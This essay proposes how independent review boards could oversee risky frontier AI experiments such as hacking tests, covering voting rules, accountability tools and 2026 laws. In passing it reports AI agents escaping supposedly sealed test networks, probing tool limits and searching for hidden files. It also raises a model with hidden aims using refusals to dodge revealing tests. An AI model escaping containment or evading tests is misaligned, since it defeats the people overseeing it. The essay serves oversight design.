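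An in-house board might be too willing to refuse experiments that could reveal dangers in its own company's models. Suppose a dangerous-capability evaluation could show that a model due for release next week can break into banks. The board could block the test and look cautious, and nobody outside the company would learn what the test might have shown.

### Tools for catching wrong decisions

| Tool | Catches wrong approvals? | Catches wrong refusals? |
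|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes, if the board must also explain approvals | Yes |
| Publication after a delay | Yes | Yes, if it includes refusals |
| Appeal to a second board | Only if someone besides the applicant can appeal | Yes |
| Accreditation | Rarely | Rarely |
| Planted test plans | Yes | Yes, if some of the plans are safe |
| Random audit of work declared harmless | Yes, for work that skipped review | No |
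| Outside review of past decisions | Yes | Sometimes |

Requiring written reasons is the easiest way to hold a review board to account, and it makes the other ways work better. At an AI company, the board should have to explain its approvals in particular. It might have to state what convinced it that a network was isolated, who disagreed, and what evidence would change its mind. Reasons written after an accident are much less useful, and Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to exist before anyone acts on the decision. They also want it to show whether the person in charge accepted, overrode or ignored each objection.

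Publishing the reasons lets other people find mistakes, but only if they can see what has changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks with the companies' accounts of the revisions. The accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention counts as identifying a change. 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed one. The exact percentages are uncertain because a Claude model did the first round of coding and Zhu individually checked only about a third of it. But even 30% is high enough to suggest that a board should list every change it makes to its standing conditions.

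In Britain, a researcher whose study is refused can appeal to a second committee. That is fairer than the Chinese rule for AI projects, which sends the appeal back to the body that made the decision. But a second board's approval doesn't prove that the first was wrong to refuse. Nine of the 12 British committees in Gale's exercise approved the trial on premature babies, so a researcher refused by one of the other three would have had a nine-in-eleven chance of approval from another committee picked at random. For a hazardous AI experiment, the second board should have to identify the first board's mistake before overruling it.

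Appeals also don't correct wrong approvals, because an applicant who gets permission has no reason to appeal, and the owners of the servers at risk don't know about the plan. A board could fix this by letting any dissenting member, or an evaluator working inside the company, refer an approval to the second board.

Accreditation is the least promising tool. The country's only active accreditor of research protection programs accredits about 200 American organizations and charges about $13,000 to $91,000 for the initial review. Its site visitors read policies and interview staff, but they don't audit the board's meetings or decisions. Federal officials told GAO that no evidence shows accreditation makes boards better.

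An inspector can test a board's decisions by submitting fake research plans. GAO did this in 2009, and Coast IRB approved its study of a fake medical device. GAO's 2023 report lists mock protocols among the methods that experts have suggested but hardly anyone has studied. For AI, an outside inspector could submit a plan for a hacking test in which the supposedly sealed network has an open connection, as it did in Anthropic's test. The inspector should also submit some safe plans that sound alarming, to see whether the board refuses them.

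Planting a few flawed plans to test a board wouldn't prove much, because a board that misses one flawed plan in ten would still catch all of ten planted ones about a third of the time. The members might also recognize a fake, since only a few companies run such experiments. The inspector would therefore need a company's help to make the plans convincing, and that company would have to keep the secret from its own reviewers.

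The new biology policy allows random audits of up to 25% of the declarations in which researchers say their work is harmless. Random audits are a good way to find out whether people often misuse an exemption, but they are unlikely to catch rare disasters. If each of Anthropic's four known incidents had involved a single run, a random sample of 1,000 of its 141,006 evaluation runs would have had less than a 3% chance of including any of them. An auditor of AI research would do better to take most of the sample from runs with capable models or reduced safeguards, and a small part from other runs.

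Outsiders can also review a board's past decisions. GAO describes how federal inspectors did this for SUPPORT, a trial that compared oxygen levels for premature babies. In 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections concluded that the lead site's board had approved a consent form that left out foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death for babies given less oxygen. The office then put its enforcement on hold while it wrote guidance on which risks count as foreseeable, which it still hadn't finished in January 2023.

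The inspectors already knew that more babies had died in the low-oxygen group, and knowing the outcome makes a risk look more foreseeable than it did beforehand. Reviewers of old AI decisions could avoid some of this bias by reading a mix of failures and uneventful runs without being told how each turned out. A board's refusals are harder to check, but sometimes another company will run a similar experiment, and the reviewers could then compare the result with what the board had feared.

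### How much has to stay secret

All these tools depend on someone reading the board's files, and companies have good reasons to restrict who does. A plan for a hacking test may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that even someone who can only send questions to a model may be able to extract some of its training data or train a copy of it. Removing company names from published decisions wouldn't help much, because there are only about six companies at the frontier and rivals could often guess which one had asked to run a particular experiment.

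Companies also use secrecy in ways that are harder to defend. Zhu found that Anthropic publishes a list of changes to one of its compliance documents but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check whether the list is accurate.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting a company withhold the content of a decision record but not its existence. The company would have to say why it is withholding anything and for how long. This seems about right, although a fixed period wouldn't suit every secret. Details of a training method may lose their commercial value within a year, while a way of breaking into a common type of server stays dangerous until owners fix their servers. In the meantime, an outside reader with full access could check whether the published summary is fair.

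### Four tests for a claim of control

Companies often say that they have strong oversight, and Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest four things to ask for before believing them:

- **A named person.** Someone with defined authority made the decision and can answer for it afterwards. A committee or a job title isn't enough.
- **A date.** The arrangement came into force on a particular day, or will.
- **A number.** Somebody else can measure it, such as how many decisions people challenged and how many changed as a result.
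- **A stop that someone has used or tested.** A test should take place under independent observation. If nobody has ever used or tested the stop, the company should admit it.

OpenAI's account of July 2026 does badly on the first test because it doesn't identify who approved the restart on July 7. Anthropic has stopped work at least once, when it halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. The researchers warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because many stops could mean either alert supervisors or careless planning. They think the most useful number is how many decisions changed after a challenge.

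The tests are easy to apply, and a company could publish its answers without revealing anything about its models. But requiring a named person is awkward for a board that votes, and it could make Schneider's problem worse. Under the proposal, the public learns who was responsible for the decision, while the names of those who objected stay confidential so that junior staff can speak up safely. This makes sense inside a company that leans toward approval, but it would give members of an independent board that already leans toward refusal one more reason to say no. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly address this by asking later reviewers to judge how someone made a decision rather than how it turned out. An independent board could also name the members who vote to refuse.

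### What the law requires at the end of 2026

| Law | In force at the end of 2026? | Does it reach internal experiments? | Does it say who must review them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Through risk summaries and reports of serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it starts on January 1, 2027 | In much the same way | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, it starts in 2027 and 2028 | In much the same way, plus a yearly audit | No, but it has rules for auditors |
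| EU AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models | It exempts most research before release, though a voluntary code covers development | No |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of using their models internally and their "internal governance practices", which need not include a review board. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but these need only cover catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

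Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger California's duty to report incidents. The duty mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception clearly raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An experiment can therefore go badly wrong without the developer having to report it to the state.

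The law protects some people who might report a reckless board. A developer may not punish safety staff for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This protection doesn't cover a researcher who takes the same concern to an outside evaluator such as METR.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline for reporting an incident, 72 hours instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator and makes large developers pay the office's running costs in proportionate shares. The office will supervise disclosures, not approve experiments, but its funding arrangement is a working legal model for making companies fund their overseers without choosing them.

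Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reads the EU AI Act's exemption for testing before release as covering training too. The Act's treatment of internal use is less clear. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that an exemption for purely internal processes doesn't extend to models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable ones. A company that uses such a model in its daily work may therefore have duties that it wouldn't have if it were only testing a prototype.

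The voluntary code that accompanies the act goes further. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to describe who is responsible for this. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the final version also requires independent outside evaluation in most circumstances. But a signatory only has to describe whether outsiders' views affect its decision to continue developing a model, so it could comply by stating that they have no effect. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that EU officials expect to rely on talks with companies for enforcement and to use their formal powers if talks fail.

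Illinois comes closest to checking the people in charge. Most of its law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), but the yearly audits begin in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real power to carry them out. An auditor could reasonably ask, on that basis, who can halt an experiment and when they last did. The company must publish the report within 30 days but may redact it first, and state officials are entitled only to the redacted version.

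## Who should sit on a board for frontier AI experiments?

A board for frontier AI experiments should probably consist mostly of security engineers, AI safety researchers and people who have run safety reviews in other hazardous industries. No voting member should work for a company whose experiments the board reviews, though the company's staff should answer the board's questions. How the board votes matters as much as who sits on it, because the same seven people could miss one in eight dangerous plans or almost none, depending on how many objections it takes to stop an experiment.

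No such board exists yet, so these conclusions rest on the record of other boards and on proposals that nobody has tried.

### What people have proposed

The most detailed design predates today's chatbots. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, proposed a committee at each research institution, with at least seven members who know how to design and program AI. At least one would be a community member with no tie to the institution. The design borrows most of its structure from the committees that review hazardous biology. It sorts projects into four risk groups, according to how badly they could interfere with people's welfare or decisions and whether anyone could correct the damage. Autocorrect is in group 2, and a superintelligent system that can copy itself is in group 4. A federal committee would also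 review the most serious projects.

A hacking test fits this scheme badly. It takes place on a practice network, where nobody's welfare or decisions seem to be at stake, so the scheme could place it in a low group. Studying a purchased commercial model would be exempt, although some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a public model. Jordan also didn't want the committee to criticize research methods, which would have kept the committee from asking whether OpenAI's tasks had solutions. Sending the hardest cases to a higher body is still a good idea.

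A company could instead create an ethics board, either from its own staff or as a separate organization. Existing AI ethics boards have had between 5 and 22 members. A board's power depends on the legal basis for its rights. If a company agrees by contract to obey its board and then breaks that contract, it will typically owe compensation, but it can still run the experiment. Rights that come with a special class of shares are easier to enforce. The board would also have to meet often. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year, which would be too few for reviewing hacking tests.

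Rosenbacke and colleagues propose two bodies with very different jobs. The first would read companies' public answers about who can stop their work, and publish whether those answers hold up. Its five to seven members would include one each from AI safety research, investment, law or supervision, an industry that uses AI, and a field with long experience of accountability, such as public health. It wouldn't review experiments, which explains why it has a seat for an investor and none for a security engineer. No AI company or fund that it judges could have a seat.

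Their second body is much closer to a review board. An independent team inside each company, paid from a shared fund, could stop any action on a short published list. The list covers starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, and letting agents operate outside a sealed test environment. The team couldn't have used the last item to stop OpenAI's plan in July 2026, because the company expected the agents to stay inside. It could have acted once they got out, if someone had told it. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't specify which professions this team needs, even though it would have far more power than the first body.

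A more unusual proposal is for reviewers to weigh the interests of the AI systems in an experiment. One reason is that some systems might be capable of suffering. Another is that future systems might be more willing to bargain with people who have a record of treating AI honestly. Reviewers could let a model refuse a small share of experiments, perhaps 1%, or watch for signs of distress. They could also have researchers tell the model afterward that a distressing scenario wasn't real. However, a model with hidden aims could use its refusals to avoid tests that might expose it.

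Jordan's related idea was to have one member speak "for" the AI, as veterinarians speak for the animals on animal research committees. Giving that member a vote on hacking tests seems premature, because nobody knows what a model's interests are. But having a reviewer check that researchers tell models the truth would also protect people. Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access when they did, and such a reviewer might have found the open connection.

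Most newer proposals deal with releases or training runs. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes one that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. He wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the brokerage industry funds and a federal regulator oversees. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a federal commission whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with neither party holding more than half the seats plus one.

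*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests starting by having companies notify the government of planned frontier training runs. They would later submit risk assessments and might eventually need approval. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) comes closest to covering experiments. It describes an international body that could require advance approval for high-risk AI research. Governments would have to agree to create the body, which could take years.

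| Proposal | Members | What triggers review | Power | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's committee | At least seven, one from outside | The project's risk group | Approves, or refers to a federal committee | Research institution |
| Company ethics board | 5 to 22 on existing boards | Whatever its charter covers | Advice, unless the company grants more | Company or separate organization |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues' public body | Five to seven, from different fields | Companies' answers about control | Publishes its judgment | Independent foundation or association |
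| Rosenbacke and colleagues' supervisor | Independent team | Large training runs, releases, agents outside a sealed environment | Can stop them | Inside each company |
| Review of AI systems' interests | Open | Experiments that might harm or mislead an AI system | Suggests changes | Company, regulator or consultants |
| Hassabis's industry body | Open | A coming release | Tests the model | Industry, under a federal regulator |
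| ControlAI's commission | Commissioners from both parties | Computing power and capability | Sets and enforces rules | US Commerce Department |
| International body | AI researchers, policymakers, ethicists, security experts | High-risk research | Approves beforehand | International organization |

OpenAI never meant to release its July prototype, so tests before release wouldn't have covered it. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also address risky internal uses of advanced models. A board for experiments would have to start with those internal uses.

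### What each seat would add

| Seat | What this person might catch | Likely bias | Vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher, who studies how to make AI pursue the goals people intend | What agents might do when a task goes wrong | Wants to see the results, and has friends at the companies | Yes |
| Security engineer | Open connections, shared passwords, gaps in monitoring | Expects familiar attacks, and may sell services to AI companies | Yes |
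| Domain specialist | How much damage an accident would do in a hospital, say | Overrates the importance of their own field | Yes, in that field |
| Safety professional from another industry | Confusion over who can stop or restart a test | Expects machines to behave predictably | Yes |
| Lawyer | Reporting duties, promises that nobody can enforce | Worries about lawsuits more than accidents | No |
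| Company insider | How the model and the network really work | Has a job, shares and colleagues to protect | No |
| Government official | Threats that only intelligence agencies know about | Follows political priorities | No |
| Public member | Whether the knowledge is worth the risk to strangers | Defers to the specialists | Yes, on general rules |

The alignment researcher's bias is the hardest to predict. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Someone with that view might refuse any experiment on a dangerous model, or approve a reckless experiment because the findings could save lives. A board shouldn't assume that the member most worried about AI will be the most cautious about experiments.

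Two security engineers would be better than one, because the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic both involved networks that were less isolated than people thought. Ideally, one would build isolated networks for a living and the other would break into them. The domain specialist should change with the experiment. A hacking test needs somebody who runs computers for a hospital or a cloud company, while a test of a model's knowledge of viruses needs a virologist.

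Safety professionals know how a calm, competent organization can still cause an accident, but their experience comes from slower machines. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that, unlike an aircraft, an AI system may be able to read a checklist and plan around it.

A review board must include company insiders to explain the plan, because nobody else knows an unreleased model well, but outsiders should make the decision. Stelling and colleagues quote an Anthropic policy that leaves deployment decisions to insiders. The chief executive and another senior officer decide whether to deploy a model, then share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

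Government officials could attend the board's meetings and share warnings without voting. A government can enforce the board's decisions, which is a reason to make officials full members. However, Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a federal review with intelligence staff, under the direct influence of large technology companies, would be no better than relying on chief executives. An intelligence agency might also want the hacking ability that a test is meant to measure. Government expertise doesn't guarantee a safe test either. OpenAI has disclosed that its models went beyond the intended boundaries in several outside evaluations, including one that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran.

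*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes bodies that could veto military and surveillance uses of AI. Civil rights advocates and people from surveilled communities would have as much power on them as technical experts, because they know things about the harm that experts don't. This argument is reasonable when applied to surveillance, which falls on particular groups, but it is harder to apply to a hacking test, which could affect anyone who owns a server. The domain specialist would bring some of the needed knowledge about harm, and public members are better suited to deciding how much risk to allow than to reading test plans.

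A board of seven might have two security engineers, an alignment researcher, a safety professional, a rotating domain specialist and two members of the public. All seven would set the rules for whole classes of experiments, and the specialists would apply them. The board would need only one AI researcher without ties to the companies, and finding one is difficult but probably possible.

### How many objections should stop an experiment?

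Suppose seven members judge each plan independently, each spotting a real danger 70% of the time and wrongly objecting to a safe study 10% of the time. These rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

If one objection is enough to block a plan, the board approves a dangerous plan only when all seven members miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.3⁷, or about 0.0002, so the board catches 99.98% of dangerous plans. But it also blocks 52% of safe studies, because the chance that none of the seven members objects to a safe plan is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

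Under a majority rule, it takes four objections. If *p* is the chance that one member objects, the chance that exactly *k* of the seven object is:

C(7, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(7 − *k*)

Here C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of seven. Adding the results for four to seven objections gives 87% for dangerous plans and 0.3% for safe ones. The table applies each rule to 1,000 plans, 10 of them dangerous.

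| Objections needed to block | Dangerous plans caught | Safe plans blocked | Dangerous plans approved, out of 10 | Safe plans blocked, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | 52% | 0.002 | 516 |
| 2 | 99.6% | 15% | 0.04 | 148 |
| 3 | 97% | 2.6% | 0.3 | 25 |
| 4 | 87% | 0.3% | 1.3 | 3 |

An American IRB with seven members present follows the last row, because four must approve a study. A Chinese committee of seven follows the third, because five must approve. Lowering the number of objections needed to block a plan from four to three would stop about one more dangerous plan per 1,000, but it would also block about 23 more safe ones. That is probably a good trade if the dangerous plan could wreck a hospital's servers. Going from three to two is harder to justify, because it would block another 123 safe plans and stop an average of only 0.25 more dangerous ones.

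The consequences of a wrong objection matter too. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how mission control polls every station before a rocket launch, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. That rule makes sense when an objection only causes a delay while somebody checks a valve, but much less sense if each objection ends a research project.

All these figures are too favorable if members think alike. Suppose all seven trained in the same field and share a blind spot that covers a fifth of all dangers. Each spots 87.5% of the other dangers, so each still catches 70% overall. Under a single-objection rule, the board now misses one in five dangerous plans, up from about one in 4,600. If members' mistaken objections are still independent, the board also still blocks half of all safe studies, even though it catches barely more dangerous plans than it would under a majority rule.

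Members with different backgrounds create the opposite problem. Say a plan has an open internet connection that only the network engineer is likely to notice. The engineer objects 90% of the time, and each of the other six members has a 10% chance of objecting for some reason. A single-objection rule stops this plan 95% of the time, but a majority rule stops it only 1.4% of the time because the other members usually outvote the engineer.

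A sensible solution is to let each specialist block a plan alone, but only on their own subject. A security engineer could hold up a test until someone proves that the network is isolated, but would have only one vote on whether the knowledge gained is worth the risk. Blocking a plan on that kind of question could take three objections.

Members should also write down their views before they meet, since people on IRBs often defer to whoever seems most expert. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a rule in the Talmud that if every judge voted to convict, the accused went free, because a court without any dissent had stopped examining the case. If members judged independently, unanimous approval would be strong evidence that a plan was safe, since it would happen for 48% of safe plans and only 0.02% of dangerous ones. Unanimous approval is less trustworthy when members copy one another, so a board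 that approves every plan unanimously should check whether they do.

### A hacking test, from plan to shutdown

Suppose a company wants to know whether an unreleased model is better than its last one at breaking into computers. It plans to run 600 tasks over a week with the model's hacking filters off.

The project's leader describes the test on a short form, and a duty officer who works for the board assigns it to a tier. The leader shouldn't choose the tier, because a lower one means less waiting and the leader would have a reason to pick it. Tier 1 covers tests of weak models on a sealed network, which can start at once. Tier 2 covers classes of tests that the board has already approved, and software checks the conditions before each run. Tier 3 covers stronger models and new setups, and people have to read the plan.

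The tier depends on how capable the model is, but that is what the test is supposed to find out. Even the developer may be unsure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had determined only that its coming Astra system "may have reached" a critical level of hacking ability. The duty officer should therefore assume that an untested model is stronger than its predecessor, which puts this test in tier 3.

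**Reviewing it.** A panel of three reads the plan within two working days: a security engineer, the alignment researcher and the safety professional. If any of them objects, the plan goes to the full board. On the same invented rates, that would send up 97% of dangerous plans and 27% of safe ones. The panel asks about isolation, monitoring and restarts, which OpenAI's failure showed to be important, and each member adds questions of their own:

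- The security engineer asks whether anything inside the test network can talk to anything outside it. At OpenAI, a shared service that downloaded software gave the agents an indirect route out.
- The alignment researcher asks how the model behaved in training when it got stuck. OpenAI later found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools had become more common during a training run that contributed to its prototype.
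- The safety professional asks when somebody last practiced stopping a run, and how long it took.

The panel also consults the domain specialist, who runs a hospital's network. The specialist asks how the owner of a damaged computer would learn of the damage. OpenAI's new incident plan is supposed to specify who decides about notifying owners.

The panel can't check the answers without seeing the company's records. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can question a model but get little background information. At the highest, they can see its inner workings and get comprehensive information. The panel needs something close to the top level for information, though it may not need the model's inner workings. Companies may give less access than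 they promise. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot program appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If the company withholds a record the panel needs, the panel should treat this as an objection.

Here the panel approves the test on condition that the company first runs 20 tasks with people watching and shows the panel the results before starting the other 580.

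The monitoring software, the company's on-call engineer, and the board's on-call reviewer can each pause the test without anyone's permission. OpenAI already lets staff end an experiment when its software pages them. Letting a single objection pause the test works well here because a mistaken pause delays the company by only a few hours.

On the third night, an agent scans a computer outside its target and the software pauses the run. The engineer thinks the scan is harmless and wants to continue. A similar judgment kept a test going at OpenAI on June 27. Here, a named manager and the panel must both agree to restart the run, and the panel first reads what the agents wrote to see whether they were trying to escape. If the manager thinks the panel is being unreasonable, the company can appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest keeping emergency stops short unless an outside body extends them,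 which would prevent one nervous reviewer from blocking a project for months.

### Reasons not to have a board

A careful company may lose to a careless one. Sahoo and colleagues describe this problem in military research, where institutions that hold back put themselves at a real disadvantage and less restrained competitors gain. If strict boards slow down only the companies that accept them, the people who take the fewest precautions could end up with the most capable models.

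For hacking tests, this objection is fairly weak. A two-day review is a small burden compared with the oversight OpenAI already does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. The objection is much stronger for the largest training runs, where a company could lose its lead because of a delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that stops on training and releases should become binding only once a set number of companies have signed up, just as some treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. They also point out that even Cold War enemies agreed in 1987 to inspections of their missile sites. But missiles are easier to count than experiments on rented computers, and companies that never sign would still be free to go ahead.

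A board could also make people feel safer than they are. Sahoo and colleagues call this "laundering," meaning that a record of careful discussion takes the place of a changed decision. They propose a binding veto and support it with a simple mathematical model. With six organizations in a chain of decisions, 13% of responsibility is enforceable in the model without a veto and 100% with one. But the 100% is an assumption, so the model can't show that vetoes work. A board with a veto would still approve dangerous plans if it had poor information.

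The voting figures give a rough idea of how much false reassurance would make a board harmful. Suppose that without a board, 10 dangerous plans in 1,000 would go ahead. With independent members and a three-objection rule, that many would get through only if managers became so careless that about 350 of the 1,000 plans were dangerous. If the members share the blind spot described above, 50 would be enough. A fivefold rise in dangerous plans is easier to imagine, especially if managers start to treat the board's approval as a guarantee of safety. The board could reduce this risk by listing in each approval what it didn't check.

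Companies don't need a board for routine tests. Software can check whether a network is sealed, a checklist can cover most of the panel's questions, and an engineer with the authority to stop a test can act faster than any committee. That is why tiers 1 and 2 involve so little review. But a checklist can't replace a board for riskier tests, because a company that writes its own checklist can also waive it when a release is late. OpenAI's managers could restart the hacking tests on July 7 without asking anyone outside the company, and a better checklist wouldn't have changed that.
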